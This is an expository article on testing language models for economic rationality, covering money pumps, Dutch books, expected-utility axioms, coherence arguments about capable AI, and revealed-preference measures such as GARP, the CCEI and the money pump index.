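# Testing language models for economic rationality and exploitability

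## Preferences, utility and money pumps

Economists call an agent rational, in a narrow sense, when its choices are consistent with each other, whatever it wants. To test this, they offer the agent a series of choices and check whether one stable set of preferences could account for all of them. Economists developed these tests for people, and researchers now give them to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One reason is that an agent whose choices are inconsistent can in principle lose money to anyone who notices.

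The standard money-pump example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates this cycle with a job candidate in a dean's office in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate cares more about rank than about small differences in pay, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the $1,000 difference between A and C is large enough to outweigh rank, so the candidate prefers C to A.

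The candidate holds A. The dean offers to replace it with C for a $20 bribe, and the candidate pays because C has a much higher salary. The dean then offers B in exchange for C and another $20. The candidate pays again because B carries more prestige for slightly less money. For a third $20, the dean offers A back, and the candidate accepts because A beats B on the same grounds. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and nothing in these preferences prevents the same trades from happening again. This is a money pump, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave the agent worse off. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

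The dean's scheme works only on a candidate who judges each offer as if no other would follow. In a version where only the last trade carries a fee, a candidate who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. At the third offer, the candidate will prefer A− (contract A minus the fee) to B, so accepting the second offer means ending up with A−. The candidate prefers C to A−, so they take C at the first offer, refuse the second, and lose nothing.

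*Money-Pump Arguments* repairs the argument by having the dean ask for the money first. The dean now opens by offering A−, which means that the candidate pays the fee, keeps A and gets no more offers. A candidate who refuses will be offered B, and one who also refuses B will be offered C. Reasoning backwards again, the candidate would take C over A at the end, and so would take B over C one step earlier. Refusing to pay therefore leads to B. The candidate prefers A− to B, so even with foresight the candidate pays, although turning down every offer would have kept A for free. The argument requires that the candidate know the whole scheme, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of bad preferences. For the same reason, exploitability here means how much an adversary can extract from an agent for certain when the adversary knows no more about the world than the agent does.

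### Preference and utility

A preference is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from the relation "at least as preferable as" and uses it to define strict preference and indifference. An agent strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as preferable as B but B is not at least as preferable as A. If each is at least as preferable as the other, the agent is indifferent between them.

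A utility function gives each option a number such that the agent always picks the available option with the highest number. The candidate in the dean's office has no utility function, because the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Only the order of the numbers matters. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent that agent's preferences, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

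Economists can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from what an agent chose and what else it could have had. They call the result revealed preference. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, so an agent could choose without having a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if preferences are just choices, as on the economists' reading, an agent that must choose automatically has a preference about everything.

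### The four axioms and the representation theorem

Many options involve chance, and comparing a sure thing with a gamble requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are, not just their order. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this rule can describe an agent exactly when the agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain conditions, or axioms. A lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities.

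Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. To distinguish this from indifference, we can add a cent to the apple. An indifferent person should then prefer the apple with the cent, so someone who still prefers neither option has a preference gap.

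An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The dean's candidate violates this condition, but more ordinary preferences can violate it too. Suppose someone has a sweet tooth but wants to limit sugar for health. They cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, so they choose the smaller amount in each pair. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, so they choose three.

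Independence concerns lotteries that share a part. If an agent prefers X to Y, it should still do so after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both. Suppose a person takes $1 million for sure over an even chance of $3 million, but takes a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into each side, so the ranking should not have flipped. No utilities fit both choices. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the first choice requires the utility of $1 million to be more than half that of $3 million, and the second requires it to be less than half. (Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a separate condition, about what happens when a further option joins the menu.)

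The continuity axiom rules out treating any outcome as so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable. Many people believe they would refuse any gamble between death and a gain of $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which is such a gamble because crossing carries a small risk of death.

Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. (The theorem also needs a technical assumption about lotteries whose prizes are lotteries.) The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it measures the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose someone likes Cardiff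 best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, with Cardiff's utility set at 1 and Amsterdam's at 0. If they are indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the theorem's proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The theorem's premises are about how an agent ranks lotteries, and its conclusion is about how that ranking can be described. Neither is about exploitation. Showing that someone can take money from an agent that violates an axiom requires a further argument for each axiom, with assumptions about how the agent plans and what it knows about later offers. Gustafsson defends such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and concedes that the one for continuity is only almost a money pump. The arguments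 also depend on one another, since the one for transitivity assumes completeness.

### Dutch books

The counterpart of a money pump for probabilities, rather than preferences, is a Dutch book, a set of bets priced at an agent's own stated probabilities that loses it money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the simplest case. An agent assigns probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. It should then be willing to pay 51 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if the statement is true and the other worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets collects $1.02 and pays out exactly $1.

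The Dutch book theorem states that if an agent's betting odds break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that odds which obey the laws allow no such set (given limits on which bets count). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses that the loss is sure only if the agent places the bets. The agent can decline them, and if a bookmaker takes the wrong side of the same bets, the agent is sure to gain.

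The example also helps separate three findings that people tend to conflate when they use the word "exploitable". The first is an inconsistency between answers, here two stated probabilities that add up to 1.02. The second is the loss that a researcher computes from those answers, here two cents. The third is an actual loss, which the agent incurs only if someone offers the tickets and the agent buys both.

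### How researchers obtain a choice from a language model

A language model takes in a text prompt, computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, and repeats. A researcher who wants to know its preferences has to ask in writing. Researchers commonly use a forced choice, in which the prompt describes two options, labels them A and B, and instructs the model to reply with one of the labels. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked models to pick the funnier of two jokes, with the jokes in random order and the instruction worded four ways.

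A single-letter answer does not show how strong a preference is. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for using models as judges of other models' answers, measures strength by taking the raw scores for the tokens "A" and "B" at the start of the reply and rescaling those two alone so that they add up to 1. This takes little compute, but *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) avoids it because a chat model's token probabilities may not stay calibrated through the later training that turns it into an assistant. It instead asks the same question several times and estimates probabilities from the counts of each answer. With four answers per prompt, it treats four identical answers as a probability of 0.9, so it cannot distinguish a fairly strong preference from an overwhelming one.

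A model can give different answers to the same question, most obviously because it draws its tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token. Answers can still vary at temperature 0 because computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to this effect, because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions.

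The effect is small when the model has a clear preference. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on preferences between films at temperature 0. The models repeated the same choice 95.9% to 100% of the time, and the exceptions were concentrated in close comparisons.

Presentation has a larger effect. In the judgments behind *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, swapping the labels A and B had little effect on preferences, but changing which answer came first had a considerable one. The strength of preference in one order correlated only 0.65 to 0.72 with its strength in the other. The preferred answer stayed the same across all four combinations of label and order for only 54% to 55% of the pairs. A researcher who used a single order would have recorded many preferences that depended partly on which answer came first.

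Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate thinking before they answer. The letter then depends on that reasoning, and two runs that reason differently can end on different letters. Testers control less of this than they used to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* documents a mode for newer Claude models in which the model determines the amount of reasoning for each request.

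For these reasons a model's "preference" is usually a choice frequency. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a protocol fairly typical of current practice. They put each pair of statements to a model 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order, with reasoning on in some runs and off in others, and recorded the share of trials each statement won. Comparing one set of seven statements with 30 fixed alternatives took 4,200 calls. In separate sessions like these, a model has no access to its earlier answers, whereas the dean's candidate knew which contracts had already changed hands.

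A choice frequency of 50% does not necessarily indicate indifference, because a model that always picked the first option would also score exactly 50% on every pair under this protocol. A forced choice cannot detect a preference gap, because the question assumes completeness. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness. The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of cases, all of which a forced choice would have recorded as preferences.

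Besides offering models pairs of options, researchers have them divide budgets between goods, price gambles, state probabilities and trade. They check the budget choices for consistency using the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), much as they check choices between pairs for transitivity. According to an old argument about advanced AI, agents would lose their exploitable inconsistencies as they became more capable. Language models have become far more capable since researchers began to test them. Do these tests show whether capable models have become hard to exploit?

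## What coherence arguments predict about capable agents

Coherence arguments start from the claim that adversaries can exploit agents that break certain consistency rules, and conclude that capable agents, including AI systems, will come to obey those rules. This prediction about AI predates ChatGPT by about fifteen years. Most later discussion of it goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s.

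### Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's arguments

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. He predicted that systems that can improve themselves will express their goals as utility functions and act more and more like the rational agents of economics. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) defined an exploited system as one that loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position. This can happen without an adversary, though one could increase the loss by charging for each leg of the trip.

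Competitors look for weaknesses in how agents make decisions and take money from agents who have them. In biology, rival species also exploit each other's weaknesses. Omohundro thought both pressures make agents more rational, but only by punishing weaknesses that a rival is currently exploiting. An AI system that can inspect and change its own design could also repair weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Omohundro expected it to do so "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". This qualification matters because working out the best choice in every situation takes more computation than any real system has.

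Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, put the idea in terms of dominated strategies, where one strategy dominates another if it does strictly better. Paying to go round a cycle of preferences is the obvious example, but an agent can also follow a dominated strategy without ever stating a preference. Suppose Alice starts with eight apples and an orange, then trades the eight apples for two oranges, one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. Alice ends with five apples and an orange. Whatever an orange is worth to Alice, making no trades would have left three more apples.

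No trading partner is necessary either. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1 million on a liver transplant for one child and turns down a dialysis machine that would save three lives for $100,000, moving the money would save more people. Avoiding such waste means behaving as if a life had one consistent price, even if the administrator would be horrified to name it. (An option too large for the remaining budget is an exception.)

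Yudkowsky's example for the independence axiom involves a switch with two settings. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets nothing or plays a game. The game pays $1 million for sure if the switch is at A, and has a 90% chance of paying $5 million if the switch is at B. Many people would take the sure million if the game were certain to happen. Before the toss, though, they are comparing a 50% chance of $1 million with a 45% chance of $5 million, and many prefer the second. Someone with both preferences pays a penny before the toss to move the switch from A to B. If the game goes ahead, they pay another penny to move it back.

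The general argument has three steps. An agent whose preferences break the rules of coherence will, in some situations, give up something it values for nothing. Whatever makes the agent more capable, whether training, selection among rival systems or the agent's own redesign, tends to remove this waste. A highly optimised agent will therefore look coherent to less capable observers.

The last step of the argument claims only that a very powerful machine will seem coherent to humans. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, so even such a machine might have some circular preferences. But if these are too hard for the machine to detect, humans will not detect them either, and its preferences will seem consistent to them. Similarly, a weak chess player who cannot find any mistakes in a grandmaster's game does best to expect good moves, although a stronger player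 might find several mistakes.

Researchers can therefore test the prediction simply by asking an agent a few dozen questions. If the agent is highly optimised, it should look coherent to them, and it does not if they find an inconsistency in its answers. The inconsistency is a counterexample, however, only if it makes the agent lose something it cares about. Yudkowsky notes that treating the penny as a loss assumes that the agent prefers more money to less. For an agent that does not care about money, the penny has to stand for something else, such as time the agent could have spent on its goals.

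### Foresight and keeping to a plan

The owner of the switch will not make the first payment if they can see the second coming. This is the foresight objection, and it also applies to the simple money pump, which the dean's candidate can avoid by backward induction (reasoning from the last offer to the first). Backward induction does not help when the dean asks for the fee first, because refusing A− (A minus the fee) leads to B, which the candidate likes less than A−.

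Gustafsson shows that if adding a penny to each option would leave the cycle intact, a longer series of offers makes the agent pay over $1 million at the start for something it already had.

Asking for the fee first also avoids a subtler problem with a different repair, in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. To predict the outcome under that repair, the agent must assume that it would go on choosing well even after a foolish choice, but an agent that has just chosen foolishly has little reason to assume that. When the fee comes first, the choice the agent would make by looking ahead also ends the dealings, so the agent only has to trust its own judgement at points it could reach without a mistake.

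An agent with foresight could also avoid the pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, and then doing so. It would keep A and pay nothing, but at the last offer it would have to turn down C, which it prefers to A. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson excludes it from his pumps by assuming that the right choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. On this view, the options it has already passed up and the plans it made earlier are irrelevant.

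That principle may be correct about rational agents, but the prediction is about the agents people will build. An engineer who wants a machine that does not lose money could make it keep to its plans without changing its cyclic preferences. That machine would leave the dean's office with its contract and its $60. Gustafsson's pumps are therefore better evidence about the preferences an agent ought to have than about those optimisation will produce.

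An agent with cyclic preferences can waste money without giving an exploiter a guaranteed profit. Gustafsson describes a Three-Way Money Pump in which such an agent first picks one of three branches. Whichever it picks, it ends up with A, B or C minus a fee, although another branch would have given it the same thing without the fee. The exploiter cannot predict the branch, and may have to give the agent B or C in exchange for A to collect the fee. The agent might prefer what it ends up with to what it had at the start. Gustafsson also constructs a more complex scheme, using gambles, in which the agent reliably pays to keep what it already had.

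### Agents with preference gaps

All of this concerns agents that can rank any two options. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, challenges the prediction by attacking completeness, the axiom that requires such a ranking. Yudkowsky describes a large family of coherence theorems but concedes in a footnote that the essay's own examples are only intuitive arguments that such a theorem should exist. For the full result, Yudkowsky cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, under which a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive, so it cannot show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid losses.

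Thornley then asks what an agent with incomplete preferences would lose. A preference gap, like the one between the apple and the orange, can persist when one option is slightly improved, and an exploiter can use this. Suppose the agent holds A and has a preference gap between A and B, and also between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It may trade A for B, since it doesn't prefer A, and then trade B for A−, since it doesn't prefer B. It now holds A− when it could have kept A. Unlike the dean's candidate, though, the agent didn't prefer to make either trade. It could have stopped after the first, and the exploiter would only have swapped B for A.

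Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. This always avoids the loss, because an agent that has given up A will refuse A− and keep B. The policy never makes the agent act against a preference if the agent knows the offers in advance, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X and now must choose between Y and Z. The policy could conflict with its preferences only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X while the agent preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. An agent that foresaw that both options were worse than X would not have turned X down.

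Gustafsson describes a money pump that is meant to work even on a cautious agent with preference gaps. The agent starts with A and is offered four trades in turn: A minus a small fee (A−), A minus a larger fee, B, and B minus a fee. Trading ends as soon as it accepts an offer, and if it refuses them all it keeps A. Because of the gap between A and B, the agent might accept or refuse the last offer. Refusing B therefore risks ending up with B minus a fee and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a cautious agent would accept B. At the second offer, then, the agent might either accept A minus the larger fee or refuse and go on to take B. Refusing the first offer thus risks the larger fee and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A−, so a cautious agent accepts the first offer and pays the small fee.

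Thornley's policy also defeats this scheme. An agent that has refused B will not take B minus a fee, and one that has refused the small fee will not pay the larger one. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B, so the agent has no reason to pay. Gustafsson would reply that the policy gives weight to sunk costs. This repeats the dispute over resolute choice, except that the agent never has to give up something it prefers. Training that punished losses would seem no more likely to fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences than to teach it the policy.

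The defence assumes that the agent knows what offers will come, and Thornley later doubted that assumption. In the discussion of the essay, a commenter proposed a money pump for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, the agent sometimes takes C. It then pays a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, which it could have had for free at the start. Thornley first replied that an agent with foresight would anticipate these trades and take A, but then added that it may not be reasonable to assume agents know their trades in advance when predicting what advanced AI will do. Without that assumption, Thornley said, there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences.

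The policy still prevents the loss when offers come as a surprise, but it now makes the agent refuse an improvement it wants. Once the agent has turned down A for C, it can't take B, because B is worse than A, even though it prefers B to C. Whether agents with preference gaps lose anything thus depends partly on how much they know about upcoming offers, which an experimenter has to decide when designing a test.

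### When any behaviour counts as coherent

A commuter pays to travel to the office every morning and pays again to travel home every evening. Like Omohundro's driver, the commuter ends up back at the starting point with less money. This is not a money pump, because the commuter wants to be at the office during the day and at home at night, and so is paying for two different things.

The same move can make any behaviour count as coherent, because whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every alternative. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, attributes this point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The philosopher Adam Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. If the agent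 values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, each trade was worth the penny. On this reading, the prediction that advanced AI will be coherent cannot be wrong, so it gives no information about what the AI will do.

The reply is to specify in advance what the agent's preferences are about. Yudkowsky's examples all do this. Alice cares about how much fruit is left at the end, not about the sequence of trades, and the administrator cares about lives. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) builds this restriction into a small mathematical model, in which the agent's action at each moment determines the next state and only the state at a final time has value. Under this restriction, coherence rules out some behaviour. Suppose the agent steers to outcome X from a state where it could also have reached Y, and steers to Y from another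 state where it could also have reached X. It can be maximising a utility function only if X and Y have equal utility. If it would also give up something of value to get one rather than the other, no utility function over final states fits its behaviour.

Philosophers meet a version of this problem when a preference depends on the alternatives. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle unless "staying at home" is two different outcomes, as it would be if the person felt that staying at home was cowardly when the alternative was mountaineering but harmless when the alternative was Rome. Gustafsson allows outcomes to be distinguished only by differences it would be rational to care about, such as cowardice, and not by the mere presence of another option.

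Fixing the objects of preference therefore makes the prediction non-trivial, but it requires a further assumption about what the agent cares about. Bales similarly argues that modelling advanced AI as maximising expected utility is informative only if we independently know something about its likely utility function. AI Impacts adds that the arguments apply only to agents with preferences that their own choices might thwart, so some possible systems would face no pressure towards coherence.

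Shah's point also bears on the larger claim that coherent AI systems will be goal-directed, meaning that they consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a version of that claim against Shah, arguing for a force, which is weaker than a logical implication. Shah is right that coherence alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour, but systems that care about outcomes in the world may still tend to become more goal-directed as they stop wasting effort.

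### Whether optimisation would remove the violations

Even if a violation could leave an agent worse off, optimisation will remove it only if the repair is worth the effort. Bales doubts that it always is. Company boards face fierce competition, yet they commonly decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are cyclic even though no member's are. Nobody seems to be making much money by exploiting such cycles, so either the danger is small in practice or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

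Greater intelligence might even make an agent less coherent, because an agent that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans do to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. This evidence is suggestive at best, since these animals also face much simpler choices.

Being unexploitable is less beneficial than it first appears, because a weakness does no harm unless someone exploits it. To do that, an adversary has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. An agent with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, is safe from anyone who doesn't have the mineral. An adversary who meets all these conditions will often have easier methods, such as fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, which also work on agents with perfectly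 coherent preferences.

The repair also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into making the system better at finance, which might save it more money. Fully maximising expected utility in a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, so a real system can only approximate it. And a system with cyclic preferences has a reason not to give its successor acyclic ones. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which is a loss by the original system's preferences.

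Bales also points out that an agent can violate the continuity axiom without suffering a certain loss. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.1% chance or any smaller one. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny.

These objections leave a weaker prediction, that optimisation pushes AI systems towards coherence, most strongly in situations they often meet and where someone is likely to exploit them. Omohundro's own remark about expense already allowed for much of this. Inconsistencies that cause a system losses should become rarer as systems become more capable, while harmless ones may persist indefinitely. An experiment can test this prediction only if it distinguishes the two kinds.

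### What a test must have

For an experiment on an AI system to bear on the prediction, it needs five things.

1. Fixed objects of preference. The experimenter has to establish what the agent's preferences are about, such as the goods it holds at the end. Otherwise some utility function over histories will excuse any result.
2. An agent that persists across trades. The agent that receives the second offer must hold what the first trade left it with, and must be able to take its earlier choices into account. Without this there is no one to suffer the loss, and an agent that relies on a plan or on Thornley's policy has no chance to use it.
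3. A loss that the agent cares about. Points or dollars will do only if the agent gives up other things to get more of them.
4. An adversary without extra information. Either the agent knows the schedule of offers, or chance determines them and neither side knows what comes next. A loss to a better-informed trader can happen to anyone.
5. Variation in capability. The prediction concerns what happens as agents improve, so the same trades have to go to weaker and stronger systems. A single system's losses cannot show whether optimisation is removing them.

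## Budget tasks and the GARP test

In a budget task, an agent divides a sum of money or points between goods chosen in advance, and the prices change from round to round. Economists have run such tasks with adults, children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first budget task run with a language model, and several later studies build on its design.

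A utility function can explain an agent's budget choices only if they satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which can be checked with arithmetic alone.

### From purchases to preferences

Suppose an agent has 100 to spend on two goods in each round. In the first round, a unit of the first good costs 1 and a unit of the second costs 2, written (1,2). The agent buys 20 units of the first good and 40 of the second, written (20,40). In the second round, the prices are (2,1) and the agent buys (40,20).

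At the first round's prices, (40,20) would have cost only 80. The agent could afford it and bought (20,40) instead, so economists say that (20,40) is directly revealed preferred to (40,20). This relation holds whenever an agent buys one bundle at prices at which the other costs no more. If the other costs less, the preference is strict, because the agent could have had the other bundle and something extra. Here it could have spent the full 100 on (40,30), which is (40,20) with ten more units of the second good. (The argument assumes that the agent wants more of both goods.)

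In the second round, the agent revealed the opposite preference. It bought (40,20) when (20,40) would have cost 80 and its budget of 100 would have covered (30,40). Together, the two purchases reveal a strict preference for each of (20,40) and (40,20) over the other. No utility function can represent this, because it would have to give each bundle a higher number than the other.

Over many rounds, direct comparisons form chains. If the agent bought X when it could afford Y, and bought Y when it could afford Z, then X is revealed preferred to Z even if the agent never had to choose between them. Under GARP, if X is revealed preferred to Z, directly or through a chain, the agent must never buy Z when X costs strictly less. It may buy Z when X costs the same, since it could be indifferent between them.

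*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three goods in which an inconsistency appears only across a chain of choices. The agent pays 11 for bundle 1 when bundle 2 costs 8, pays 9 for bundle 2 when bundle 3 costs 8, and pays 15 for bundle 3 when bundle 1 costs 12. The choices of bundles 1 and 3 don't contradict each other directly, because bundle 3 cost 15 when the agent chose bundle 1 and had only 11 to spend. The contradiction appears only through bundle 2. With just two goods, whenever a longer chain reveals an inconsistency, some pair of rounds does too. This makes two-good tests easy to run, but also less demanding.

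### Afriat's theorem

An agent that maximises a utility function will satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP, some utility function explains all of them. That function can be continuous, increasing and concave (roughly, extra units never add more than earlier ones did). It follows, as Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality*, that once an AI system's choices pass the GARP test, no further test of the same choices can show that they fail to maximise utility.

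The theorem replaces the search for a function with a search for a few numbers. Each round *t* gets a utility level *u* and a positive number λ, which measures how much an extra unit of money is worth in that round. For every pair of rounds *s* and *t*, these must satisfy

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle *s* at round *t*'s prices − amount spent in round *t*).

In the example, the bracket is 80 − 100 = −20 in both directions. So u(2) − u(1) must be at most −20 λ(1), and u(1) − u(2) must be at most −20 λ(2). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, which is impossible.

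Now suppose the agent had bought (40,30) in the first round and (30,40) in the second. It still spends 100 each time, but each bundle would have cost 110 in the round when it chose the other. Neither is revealed preferred to the other, so GARP holds. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, because both reduce to 0 ≤ 10.

One utility function that fits these choices assigns each bundle the lower of its costs at the two sets of prices. This gives (40,30) a utility of 100. Anything else the agent could have afforded in the first round costs at most 100 at that round's prices, so its utility is at most 100. The same reasoning applies to (30,40) in the second round. Many other functions fit these two choices equally well, and GARP doesn't distinguish between them.

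The consistent agent also gets more for its money. Over the two rounds it buys 70 units of each good for 200, while the inconsistent agent buys 60 of each.

### How economists measure a violation

GARP is pass or fail, and one careless answer in 25 can be enough to fail. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. Economists shrink every budget by the same proportion and count a rejected bundle as affordable only if it fits within the smaller budget. The CCEI is the largest fraction of the original budgets that leaves no violations. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80 out of 100. With budgets of 90, the agent could still have bought either rejected bundle with money left over, so the violation remains. With budgets of 80, it could only just have afforded them, so neither preference is strict, GARP holds, and the CCEI is 0.80.

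The money pump index instead measures how much someone could extract from the agent by trading. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) describe the trades in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, using a smaller version of the same example. An arbitrageur who knows what the agent plans to buy starts with (20,40) in stock. In the first round, the arbitrageur sells this bundle to the agent for 100 and buys (40,20) on the market for 80. In the second round, the arbitrageur sells (40,20) to the agent for 100 and buys (20,40) for 80. The arbitrageur now has the original stock and a profit of 40. The agent spent 200, so the index is 40/200 = 0.20.

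This agent buys two bundles at market prices and keeps them, whereas the dean's candidate ends up back at the starting point. The agent's loss is therefore relative to a better plan. Buying (40,20) in the first round and (20,40) in the second would have cost 160.

Kader describes trades that are closer to a traditional money pump. An agent that pays 100 for (20,40) when (40,20) costs 80 seems willing to pay at least 20 to swap (40,20) for (20,40). At the second round's prices, it seems willing to pay at least 20 to swap back. Someone who sold it both swaps would make 40. But the agent in a budget task is never offered these trades, so the 40 is a loss that a researcher computes from its answers.

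Lanier and colleagues show that the arbitrageur's seemingly unfair advantage, knowing the agent's plans, disappears over time if prices and purchases follow a stable random pattern. In the long run, an arbitrageur who knows only how often each price and each bundle occurs can extract as much per round as one who foresees every price and purchase.

In real data, an agent's choices usually contain several overlapping cycles, each with its own index. Kader's three-good example has three cycles, with indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.20, which average about 0.19. Averaging over every cycle quickly becomes impractical, because 25 rounds allow more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone, so Kader proposes estimating the average by sampling.

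### When the measures disagree

People often take a CCEI of 0.95 to mean that the agent wasted 5% of its money. Andrews cites Federico Echenique's 2021 doubts about common interpretations of the index and notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails.

That can happen when a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the one the agent bought. Suppose the agent buys (20,40) at prices (1,2), as before, but spends its second 100 on 33⅓ units of each good. The second bundle would have cost exactly 100 in the first round, and the first would have cost 80 in the second round, so GARP fails. Even a tiny reduction in the budgets makes the second bundle unaffordable in the first round and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1, the same as for an agent with no violations. But buying the two bundles in the opposite order would have cost 180 instead of 200, so the money pump index is 0.10.

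Exact ties are rare when prices are random, but near-ties give similar results. The CCEI depends on whichever link in a cycle is easiest to break, so a cycle with one weak link barely lowers it, however much money is wasted at the other links. The money pump index can change sharply after a tiny price change. If the second bundle in this example had cost 100.01 in the first round, GARP would hold and the index would drop from 0.10 to zero.

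An agent can pass GARP and still be open to this kind of arbitrage. Suppose the agent buys (20,40) at the first prices and (30,40) at the second. It couldn't afford (30,40) in the first round, when that bundle cost 110, so its choices satisfy GARP. But (20,40) would have cost only 80 in the second round. Buying the bundles in the opposite order would therefore have cost 190, while the agent paid 200, so an arbitrageur can make 10. Lanier and colleagues prove that an agent avoids all such schemes only if its choices fit a narrower kind of utility function, in which it weighs each bundle's value directly against its price in money.

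### Would a random chooser pass?

A test is informative only if an inconsistent agent is likely to fail it. In the two-round example, an agent that picked random points on its budget lines would pass eight times in nine. It would violate GARP only if its first purchase fell in a particular third of the first line and its second in a particular third of the second line.

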